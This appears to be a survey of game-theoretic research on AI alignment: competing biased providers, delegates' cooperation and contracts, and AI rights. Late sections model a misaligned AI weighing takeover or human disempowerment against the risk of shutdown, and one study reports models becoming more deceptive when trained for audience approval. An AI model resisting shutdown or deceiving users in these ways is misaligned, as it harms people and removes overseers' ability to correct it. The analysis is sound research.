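$$\sum_j w_j\,\pi\cdot q_j \;-\; J\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;-\;J\,c_{\min}(\pi).$$

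The sum is the user's weighted average score. The KL term measures how far the probabilities have moved from the original model's, and $c_{\min}$ is a further penalty for making any token much rarer than it was.

The multiplier $J$ reflects a public-good problem. Suppose there are two candidate tokens, and two objectives each give one a weighted score of 1 and the other 0. Suppose also that the original model chooses the better token 10 per cent of the time, and that $\tau = 0.1$. If the objectives bid jointly, they offer about 0.48 in total, and the model chooses the better token 93 per cent of the time. If they bid separately, each relies partly on the other's bid, so they offer only about 0.41 in total, and the model chooses the better token 87 per cent of the time. The formula puts this last figure at 84 per cent, and gives the right answer only if $J$ multiplies $c_{\min}$ but not the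 KL term. It therefore seems to overstate the loss from separate bidding.

In experiments with the small language model Alpaca-7B, the method found much better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than three alternatives. On a second task that added humour, the overall improvement was slight, and the method did worse when the trade-off was only between harmlessness and humour.

The game also takes the weights as given. A single user can choose them, but several people sharing the model would first have to agree on them, and each would have a reason to ask for more weight than they need.

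## Does competition among imperfectly aligned AI systems protect users?

People who cannot agree on how one shared AI system should behave could instead choose among several. But every developer may have commercial or political aims that keep its system from serving them faithfully. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues ask when competition between such developers can still give a user what a perfectly aligned system would.

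### The game

Each provider commits in advance to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model replies at every point in any conversation, as releasing a trained model does. The user sees these rules before deciding how to question the models. For each case, such as a patient, the user has some of the facts and the models have others. Everyone's utility depends on the user's action and the true state of the world. Providers care about what the user then does, as a drug company cares about what a doctor prescribes, and not about winning customers.

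The paper's main example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose companies A and B each make one drug and one medical AI. Drug A is better for 60 per cent of patients and drug B for the other 40 per cent. Both AI systems can identify the better drug for each patient, but the doctor can't. For everybody, the better drug is worth 0.7 and the worse one 0.3. Each company also gains 0.3 when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 0.3 when she prescribes its rival's.

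| Better drug | Prescribed drug | Doctor | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| A | B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Each company prefers its own drug for every patient, so neither is well aligned with the doctor. But the average of the two companies' utilities equals hers in every row, because their biases cancel.

If company A has the only system, it does best by revealing nothing. The doctor then prescribes drug A to everyone and gets an average utility of 0.54, while company A gets 0.84. If company B enters the market and its system reveals which drug suits each patient, B's utility rises from 0.24 to 0.64 and the doctor's rises to 0.70.

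Slanted advice might be even better for B, but it can't leave the doctor with less than 0.70 in equilibrium. The companies' utilities always add up to twice the doctor's, so if she gets less than 0.70, they get less than 1.40 between them. If either company revealed everything, A would get 0.76 and B 0.64, which adds up to 1.40. At least one company would therefore gain by revealing everything.

### The convex-hull condition

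The convex hull of the providers' utility functions is the set of all their weighted averages, and the user's utility function must lie close to it. Formally, there must be weights $w_i \ge 0$ that sum to 1 and a constant $c$ such that, for every action $a$ and state of the world $y$,

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $U_i$ is provider $i$'s utility function and $u$ is the user's. In the doctor's case, both weights are $1/2$, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are 0.

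The condition might also hold because developers try to match the user's values and miss at random, so that their errors average out. Collina and colleagues calculate how many models would be enough for this. With 10 possible actions and 100 possible states, it takes about 530 independent models to be 95 per cent sure that their simple average is within 0.1 of the user's utility for every action and state. There are far fewer leading developers than that, and their errors may not be independent.

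### Three versions of the theorem

In the first version, the user talks to all the systems before acting. The theorem assumes that a perfectly aligned system could lead the user to the best action, for instance by passing on everything it knows. In every equilibrium, the user then gets at least

$$U^* - 2\varepsilon,$$

where $U^*$ is what they would get from a perfectly aligned system. The proof is the argument about the doctor, with an allowance of $\varepsilon$ on each side of the comparison.

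Another version lets the user make mistakes. The user honestly reports how good each action currently looks, then picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\mu_a}$, where $\mu_a$ is the action's expected utility. A larger $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes, and with $m$ actions, mistakes lower the user's expected utility by at most $\ln(m)/\lambda$. This version also assumes, roughly, that the user's information is worth less to someone who already has the AI's. With just two actions, the resulting formula guarantees nothing even after 600 trillion rounds of conversation, although users may actually do much better.

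The last version assumes the least about what a system can convey. The user tries all the systems, finds which gives the best results on average, and uses only that one. Any provider that offered the ideal conversation rule would win the user, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider it was. The bound is again $U^* - 2\varepsilon$.

Several biased advisers are not enough to protect a user if the advisers ignore one another. Collina and colleagues show this with the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge's utility is the sum of the two lawyers' utilities. If each lawyer assumes that the judge hears nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer presents all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent, which is just credible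 enough for the judge to acquit them. The judge then reaches the right verdict two thirds of the time, as often as with no advice.

### Experiments on the condition and the equilibria

To test the condition, Collina and colleagues compared the best single AI system with the best weighted mixture. In one experiment, a language model stood in for the human. It was told to judge like an ordinary person and scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The same model, given 100 rewordings of those instructions, served as the AI systems. The best mixture's mean squared error was about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single system. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings by real people, it was about 71 per cent lower. The results were similar when the systems had distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

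A third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to survey questions from Americans and nine language models. For samples of 50 respondents per survey, the best mixture of models again matched individuals' answers better than the best single model, and adding models generally improved the match.

These results support the idea that a mixture can be closer to a person than any of its parts, but they don't show that $\varepsilon$ is small. The experiments measure average error, whereas the theorem requires a small gap for every action and state. The opinions a model expresses may also differ from what its developer wants users to do. On MovieLens, the simple average of all 100 systems did worse than the best single system. This suggests that the systems shared errors, although part of that error may be a constant shift, which the condition allows.

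Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria of small games with up to six providers, in which the user picks the best one. Each provider began with the rule it would use as a monopolist. Providers then took turns making offers that both they and the user preferred to the current one. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound and was usually well above it. In most cases, adding a second provider improved it significantly. But these games test the theorem and not whether real markets resemble it, because they assume that providers calculate perfectly and that the user judges them perfectly.

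### From one user to many

The original theorem has a single user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to many users with different values, where the result depends on whether providers can treat users differently.

Suppose one fact would help both Bill and Rose in their businesses. Provider 1 part-owns Bill's business and competes with Rose's, so it gains 1 if Bill learns the fact and loses 2 if Rose does. Provider 2 is in the opposite position. If the providers can personalise their models, provider 1 tells Bill and provider 2 tells Rose. If each provider must offer a single public model, a provider that reveals the fact gains 1 and loses 2, so both withhold it and neither user learns it.

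In the follow-up, Collina and colleagues prove that with personalised models, every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned system that knew only what every provider knows, so the guarantee doesn't cover knowledge that only one provider has. The proof assumes that each provider's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action, and that for each user, some combination of the providers' terms matches that user's utility. With a single public model for everyone, providers can reveal almost nothing in equilibrium. A stronger condition can rule out such equilibria, but it was harder to meet in a test that treated demographic groups as users, with errors about 40 per cent larger.

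The assumption of separate terms fails when a provider wants a candidate to win an election. The candidate needs a majority, so the value to the provider of changing one person's vote depends on how everyone else votes.

Having few providers is another obstacle when there are billions of users. With five providers, for example, weighted averages of their utility functions can vary in only four independent ways. Some users' values may be far from every such average, and competition then guarantees those users little protection.

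### When all systems err in the same direction

Biases cancel only if they point in different directions. Suppose both drug companies also gain 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug. Every mixture of their utilities then overrates drugs by 0.2 compared with no treatment. The best choice of $c$ divides this error equally between the two options, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the theorem guarantees only that the doctor loses no more than 0.2. If some patients would do slightly better with no drug, and the companies share those patients equally, both companies would lose by telling the doctor.

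There is good evidence that language models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at cases where two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. If errors have continued to become more similar as accuracy improves, today's models may be more alike.

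Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would get no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every rejection was necessarily a mistake.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably agree on them too. A factual mistake is different from a bias in what a developer wants, but shared factual mistakes still limit what competition can achieve. The theorem compares the user's outcome with that of a perfectly aligned system that has the same information, so competition won't expose a falsehood that every model has learned.

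The evidence that models also write alike is more disputed. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for metaphors about time and reported just two clusters of answers, rivers and weavers, as part of what they called an "Artificial Hivemind". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with 80.5 per cent of answers mentioning a river and 13.6 per cent a weaver. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics it tested.

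Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original study used answers to unrelated questions as its baseline for similarity. When they compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs still counted as highly similar. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study compares the models with people, but Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that models' creative answers resemble one another much more than people's do. Changing the prompt made answers more varied, so some of the similarity may be a default that users can change. These findings don't show that developers have the same aims.

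### When providers collude

A Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out several providers gaining by changing their strategies together. The convex-hull condition gives users some protection against this. If it holds exactly, anything that hurts the user lowers the weighted sum of the providers' utilities, so at least one provider with positive weight in that sum must lose. In the original example, the two drug companies can't both gain by deceiving the doctor, and neither can gain enough to compensate the other for its loss.

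This protection disappears if the stakes are unequal and providers can pay one another. If company A's stake in each prescription is nine times as large as before and B's is unchanged, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 still make the biases cancel, so the condition holds. But A now gains far more from the doctor's ignorance than B loses, and can pay B to keep quiet. Providers can also collude profitably when they share a bias.

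### When users cannot check what they are told

The theorem assumes that users know how each system behaves, draw the right conclusions from what it says, and can tell which system serves them best. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies competition for an audience that lacks these abilities.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote two sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, played by another language model with different life stories, read both pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitches that the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They repeated this with campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Afterwards, a separate language model checked messages about 1,024 new items in each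 task for harmful content.

The second method gave these results, as percentages of messages:

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
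| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The trained models won between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of contests against their original versions. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. Harmful content increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material.

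Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by about four pitches in a thousand, but Llama's disinformation on social media fell. When El and Zou gave the simulated audience demographic profiles instead of life stories, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but disinformation in elections didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The experiments therefore show only that competition for approval can increase deception.

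The main assumption these settings break is that users can evaluate what they get. The customers saw two pitches but never the product, so they couldn't learn that a claim was false. The sellers' aims also fail the convex-hull condition. If each seller only wants the customer to choose its pitch, one seller's gain is the other's loss. When these cancel, nothing is left that depends on the product's quality. In the doctor's case, both companies' concern for the patient remained.

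Sellers' selfish wish to be chosen would do less harm if customers could try the products first, because the best offer would win. Competition should therefore protect users better when they can measure results, such as whether software runs, than when they can rely only on a persuasive message. The experiments also leave out some ways real customers learn, such as reviews, repeat purchases and looking up facts.

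### People outside the conversation

The theorems protect only the person using the AI, so they don't cover effects on other people. A voter who believes a false campaign statement, for example, affects everyone the winner governs. The multi-user version of the model has no externalities between users, because each person's utility depends only on their own action and the state of the world.

Competition could therefore work perfectly for every user and still leave them all worse off than they need to be, just as Bill and Rose both keep their caps even when each has a perfectly faithful AI system.

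## What happens when every person or group has its own AI delegate?

If Bill and Rose send perfectly faithful AI delegates to deal with the caps, they still get 1 each instead of 2. Better alignment can't help because the delegates are already aligned. The delegates also need to be able to cooperate with each other. Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment and cooperation separately and prove a limit on how much principals can lose when their delegates fall short.

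### Measuring control and cooperation

Their model uses four measures, each of which is 1 at best.

| Measure | What it compares | When it equals 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | a delegate's utility function with its principal's, after rescaling both | the two have the same preferences |
| Individual capability (IC) | what a delegate gets with the best and worst it could get, given the others' actions | the delegate plays a best response |
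| Collective alignment (CA) | each delegate's utility function with the group's total | all delegates have the same preferences |
| Collective capability (CC) | the delegates' welfare with their welfare in the worst equilibrium | they do as well as their individual capabilities allow |

With $n$ principals, the gap between the best average welfare available to them, $\hat w_\star$, and what they actually get, $\hat w$, is at most

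$$\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i(1-\text{IA}_i) \;+\; r\big[(w_0-w_\epsilon)+(1-\text{CC})(w_\star-w_0)\big] \;+\; R.$$

The first term is the loss from misalignment, where $\hat m_i$ is the strength of principal $i$'s preferences and $K$ depends on the measure of distance between utility functions. In the second term, $w_\star$ is the delegates' best possible average utility, $w_0$ is their average in the worst equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ is the lowest average they might get when they also make individual mistakes. The factor $r$ converts the delegates' units into the principals'. $R$ is a correction that is zero if the conversion rate is the same for everyone.

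For the caps, only the cooperation term remains, and it equals $1-\text{CC}$. Delegates with no collective capability can lose the whole 1.

Sourbut and colleagues illustrate misalignment with two self-driving cars that each choose between the autobahn and a beach road.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Cars' utilities | Passengers' utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| autobahn | autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| autobahn | beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
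| beach | autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| beach | beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

A simple measure of individual alignment is 1 minus half the largest gap between the car's and its passenger's utilities, with each utility function rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Car 1 scores $1/3$ and car 2 scores $5/6$. Each car prefers the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers average 2.5 when they could have averaged 5. This loss of 2.5 is within the formula's limit of about 3.7.

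The passengers are guaranteed an average of 5 only if the cars are both aligned and cooperative. If each car had its passenger's utility function, there would be two equilibria, with passenger averages of 5 and 3. If the cars cooperated perfectly but kept their own utility functions, they would take different routes. They are indifferent to which car takes which route, so the passengers could again average either 5 or 3.

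Similar preferences don't guarantee cooperation either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Both want high numbers, but each does best by undercutting the other by one, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues use a version of this game to show that collective alignment can approach 1 while the players lose nearly all they could have gained.

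Even if delegates are perfectly aligned with their principals and cooperate perfectly, they guarantee only a Pareto-efficient outcome for the principals. For example, if the utilities of Bill's delegate are ten times as large as those of Rose's, delegates that maximise the sum of their utilities will favour Bill.

### Adding more delegates

Sourbut and colleagues don't prove a theorem about adding players, but their formula suggests what would happen. The misalignment term is an average, so it doesn't grow when more people get equally well-aligned delegates, and one bad delegate among a billion hardly affects it. If that delegate can harm everyone, the damage appears in the cooperation term, because the delegates' worst equilibrium is far below their best outcome.

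The cooperation term can grow suddenly. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's public-good game, players contribute when there are two of them but not when there are three. Adding a third perfectly aligned delegate therefore raises the possible loss from 0 to 0.6 per person, where it stays however many more people join.

The formula's bound on losses also becomes less informative in large games. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues measure distance as the square root of a sum of squares over all outcomes. Thirty players with two actions each have about a billion outcomes, so $\hat m_i$ can be tens of thousands of times as large as a typical difference in utility. The bound is then larger than any loss that could occur. It was already looser in their random games with a thousand outcomes than in those with ten.

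### Delegates that read each other's code

Bill can't show Rose how he will decide, but he can publish his delegate's code. Suppose his program gives the cap away if the text of Rose's program is identical to its own, and keeps it otherwise. If Rose submits the same program, they swap. If she submits anything else, she gets at most 1. The swap is therefore an equilibrium, even though they meet only once and have no court to enforce a deal. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium and proved a folk theorem for such games, much like the one for repeated games.

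One extra space in Rose's text would prevent this program from swapping. A more robust program would simulate Rose's and copy its choice, but if hers also simulates his, neither finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed that each program should, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, cooperate without simulating the other, which eventually ends the chain of simulations. If Rose always keeps her cap against such a program, she gets $1+2\varepsilon$ on average, which is less than the 2 she would get from swapping if $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

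Matching program texts can sustain cooperation among any number of players. In the public-good game, everyone could submit a program that contributes only if all the other programs are identical. Anyone who submitted a different one would get 0 instead of 0.6. But with eight billion programs, a single faulty copy would end all contributions. A program that needs only 99 per cent of the others to match would tolerate some faults, but it would also let some people drop out and enjoy the good without contributing. People would have a reason to keep dropping out until one more departure would end the contributions.

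Simulation is harder with more players. With three, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and for small $\varepsilon$ the simulations usually never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have since proved a folk theorem for simulating programs that share a source of random numbers, including in games with more than two players.

All of this assumes that the other side can check the code. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the model will do. Rose also has to know that Bill is running the program he published. Secure hardware of the kind ARIA proposes might solve the second problem, but not the first.

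### Committing first and sounding tough

The folk theorem leaves open which equilibrium the delegates will reach. This matters most in games like Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these numbers in one version:

| | Rose swerves | Rose dares |
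|---|---|---|
| **Bill swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Bill dares** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

Bill and Rose could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them an average payoff of 3. But if each expects to get 5 without an agreement, neither will accept. Each also has a reason to claim to expect 5 even if they don't.

If Bill's delegate commits to daring and Rose's delegate finds out in time, it does best to swerve. Each delegate therefore gains by committing first. If verifying a commitment takes longer than making one, both may commit to daring before either learns what the other has done, and each principal then gets −9.

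Bill can get the same advantage through his instructions. Suppose he tells his delegate to treat swerving as worth −10 whatever Rose's delegate does. His delegate will always dare, and if Rose's delegate can see this, it will swerve. Bill then gets 5, even though his delegate is badly misaligned with him. If Rose gives the same instruction, both get −9, so choosing instructions is itself a game of Chicken. Economists call this strategic delegation. Sourbut and colleagues leave it aside, which is a serious omission because selfish principals may not want perfectly aligned delegates. The problem is worse when delegates can read each other's code, since toughness helps only if the other side can see it.

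### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for agreements that principals can make without predicting what their delegates would do. The principals jointly change their delegates' instructions, telling them to consider only some strategies and to value outcomes differently. For example, two countries might tell their delegates to use only harmless weapons but to treat a clash as if the weapons were real. The delegates should then behave as before, but a clash does less harm. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every principal at least as well off as under the original instructions, whatever the delegates would have done under them.

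It is hard to prove that a delegate has the agreed goals. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead use promises about actions, which a court can check afterwards. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim the disputed part by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. They agree that each will write "navy" or "announcement" on paper, that they will reveal their choices simultaneously, and that they will then do whatever the agreement prescribes for that pair of choices.

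| Choices | Utilities by default | Utilities under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| one sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The extra utility comes from options that neither country would choose by itself. For instance, each could claim the whole seaway, with a lottery to decide which of them sends its navy. Every number in the last column is 0.6 times the default plus 2, so the countries face the same incentives as before and should make the same choices. (The paper gives −5.5 for the bottom row, but −4 is the figure that fits this rule, and an even chance of war or joint control would produce it.)

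The agreement keeps some risk of war because a country that had expected to get 5 would otherwise refuse to sign. If the agreement replaced war with joint control, sending the navy would be safe, both countries would do it, and that country would get 2.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes "renegotiation", which puts a similar idea into the delegates' code. The programs compute the outcome they would reach by default and, if it is wasteful, switch to one that is better for both principals.

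These improvements don't exist in every game. In the game of Chicken above, the players' payoffs add up to 6, the highest possible total, in every outcome except a crash. So no agreement can make one player better off in those outcomes without hurting the other, even if they can pay each other. That fixes the whole scale of payoffs, so the crash has to stay at −9 each to preserve the incentives.

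In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by bringing in an outsider. Bill and Rose play Chicken on paper but commit to an outcome with a total payoff of 6 in reality. They then pay each other so that each ends up with their payoff from the game on paper. If both dared in that game, 24 units are left over, and these go to the outsider, who bought a ticket for them in advance. If each dares with probability $1/6$, as in one equilibrium, the ticket is worth $24/36 = 2/3$. Selling it at that price raises Bill and Rose's expected total from $5\tfrac{1}{3}$ to 6.

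This method works for any number of players in nearly any game whose outcomes differ in total payoff. But every player must sign, the players need something like money to transfer utility, and the buyer must not influence the game. The players may also disagree about which improvement to choose. In tests on random two-player games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made improvements much more common but also made it harder to agree on one.

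### Contracts between delegates

A court that can check what delegates did could also enforce ordinary contracts between them. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) studies a related method in which an outsider learns how to pay AI agents to cooperate. In its test, a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. A coin of an agent's own colour is worth 1 to it and a coin of the other colour 0.2, so their combined reward is highest when each leaves the other's coins alone. During training, the outsider got them to do this with payments equal to just over 30 per cent of their total reward. New agents that learned independently under the same payment scheme did about as well.

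Somebody has to fund those payments. An outsider would have to pay Bill and Rose at least 1 each to make giving the better choice whatever the other does, and 1 is all that each gains from the swap. A contract with a fine of more than 1 for keeping the cap would cost nothing if both obeyed it.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write such contracts themselves. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two players cross a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue tiles, and each move uses up a chip of the tile's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green ones. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and a player who fails gets nothing. In the main version, players can promise to spend their own chips on each other's moves,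 and they can break these promises.

Wyse and colleagues ran six models on 80 boards, with each model playing a copy of itself. They compared games without contracts with three kinds of contract:

- In a coded tile contract, the players agree who pays for which tiles, and software makes the payments.
- In a natural-language tile contract, another model reads the negotiation at every turn and decides what it covers.
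- In a points contract, the players agree to share the points they earn for reaching the goal.

Without contracts, the models broke 32 per cent of their promises on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smaller Qwen model. Coded tile contracts raised the average joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

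On boards where each player needed the other's help, both players reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a coded contract and 46 per cent with a natural-language one. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of tiles, usually too few, but the models were more likely to treat a natural-language contract as sufficient and turn down the further trades they needed.

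On other boards, one player could finish alone but the other needed help. Without a deal, the stronger player could get 70 points and the weaker one none, but together they could get 140. Nash's bargaining solution would split the extra 70 equally, giving them 105 and 35. Without contracts, no model ever left both players better off than they would have been alone. Coded tile contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Points contracts were often one-sided, and in 39 per cent of these games only one player received any points from the other.

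These results show that enforceable contracts can help even fairly weak negotiators. But each game had only two players, who met once, and the newest models tested were from 2025. Current models may bargain much better.

### When one person has a better delegate

In CT-Bench, each model plays against itself, so the results can't show whether people with stronger models get better deals. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had different models haggle over consumer products on behalf of simulated buyers and sellers. The models got significantly different results for their users, and some buyers' agents went over budget. This supports Tomašev and colleagues' concern that unequal delegates could widen existing inequality.

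The instructions people give their delegates also affect the outcome. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, then ran more than 100,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. A principal who wants a larger share may therefore have reason to ask for a tougher delegate even when the other side can't read its code.

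## What if AI systems have goals of their own?

A delegate acts for somebody, even if it does so badly. An AI system with its own goals may want things that no person wants. People then have to rely on the system needing something from them, fearing them, or caring about them.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) begins with a game between people and one misaligned AI. Each side can attack or stay peaceful. People attack by shutting the AI down or reprogramming it, and the AI attacks by permanently disempowering or destroying people. In the table, people's payoff comes first.

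| | AI attacks | AI stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **People stay peaceful** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game with the caps, so both sides attack and get 1000 instead of 3000.

Salib and Goldstein blame the law for part of this. An AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company gains by replacing an AI that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI expects this and has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to attack first. Legal penalties would do little to deter the AI, because it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be shut down would give it little protection, because people cannot credibly promise to respect that right as AI grows more capable. A treaty against attacks would not help either, because the side that was attacked would no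 longer be able to sue.

They propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People could then, for example, give an AI system computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Courts can enforce deals of this size. Each deal benefits both sides, and the deals continue only if both sides survive.

With the payoffs above, peace becomes an equilibrium if future trade is worth more than 2000 to each side, because each side then gets more from peace than the 5000 it would get from a surprise attack. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, since a side that expects an attack gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. If trade is worth 3000 to each, a side should stay peaceful only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50 per cent. If trade is worth 7000, that limit rises to 83 per cent. The more trade is worth, the less trust each side needs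 to stay peaceful, but both still need some.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) proposes replacing Nash equilibrium with other concepts, including Berge equilibrium, in which no player would be better off if the others acted differently. Mutual peace is a Berge equilibrium even without trade. However, players have a reason to act this way only if they care about each other, so the proposal assumes much of the alignment that is in doubt.

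Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the trade argument does not cover AI systems so powerful that they need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

### The off switch as a motive

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* calculates when an AI would seize control to avoid being shut down. The AI earns 1 unit of reward per period and discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$. In each period, people shut it down with probability $p$. It can instead pay a one-off cost $C$ to take over and then run forever. It gains by taking over if

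$$C < \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

The first term is the AI's reward after a takeover, and the second is its expected reward from cooperating. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p$ is 1 per cent, the AI would give up almost 49 periods' worth of reward to take over. If $p$ is 0.1 per cent, it would give up only 8. If $p$ is 0, the AI is never better off taking over. The model leaves out any other benefit of taking over, such as extra resources, and assumes that every attempt succeeds.

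Supporters of AI rights disagree about whether people should keep an off switch. *Against Coercion* (2026) treats people's ability to turn AI off as the main reason an AI would take over. It would give an AI inalienable ownership of the computing it runs on and of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people can grant AI systems rights and still keep the switch for dangerous ones. The formula gives this compromise some support, because making shutdowns rarer greatly weakens an AI's motive to take over. But a more patient AI, with $\gamma = 0.999$, would still give up about 499 periods of reward to escape a 0.1 per cent risk of shutdown in each period.

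### Peace on bad terms

Mohseni asks what terms people would get if they and the AI reached a peaceful bargain. The two sides divide one unit of resources, and people get a share $x$. Their payoff is

$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx},$$

where $s$ measures how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and $s$ was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI makes resources more productive. If $s = 2$, people need half the resources to match their old standard of living.

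The AI's independence, $\theta$, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most what it would lose without their help, which is a share $1-\theta$. If people need half the resources, exchange alone can maintain their standard of living only while $\theta$ is below 0.5. The AI's capability doesn't affect this limit, because a more capable AI produces more in the same proportion with or without people's help.

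Even a dependent AI may pay people much less than this maximum. Bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement point, not what they had before AI. Suppose $\theta = 0.2$, so the AI would pay up to 80 per cent of the resources if it had to. Suppose also that a breakdown in talks would cost people half their old standard of living, and that they need 5 per cent of the resources to keep working. Mohseni's model then gives these results:

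| AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 | People's share of resources | People's payoff, relative to before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63% | 113% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 94% |
| close to 1 | 19% | 50% |

All three bargains are peaceful and Pareto-efficient. In the last one, people are barely better off than if talks had failed, but they have no better option.

People also have leverage if they can damage the AI. When $\theta = 1$ and people need half the resources, they must be able to destroy more than half of what the AI could produce. This becomes harder as AI grows more capable, because the same amount of damage is a smaller fraction of its output. Such an arrangement would be deterrence rather than partnership, since the AI would do better without people.

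### How much alignment people would need

Once the AI is fully independent and people can no longer threaten it, they keep their old standard of living only if it cares about them. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, the required alignment, meaning the weight it must put on people's payoff, is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + u_H'(x_h)}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is capability, the amount of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources. $x_h$ is the share that restores people's old standard of living, and $u_H'(x_h)$ is the rate at which they gain from extra resources at that share. With $s = 2$, this rate is about 0.74.

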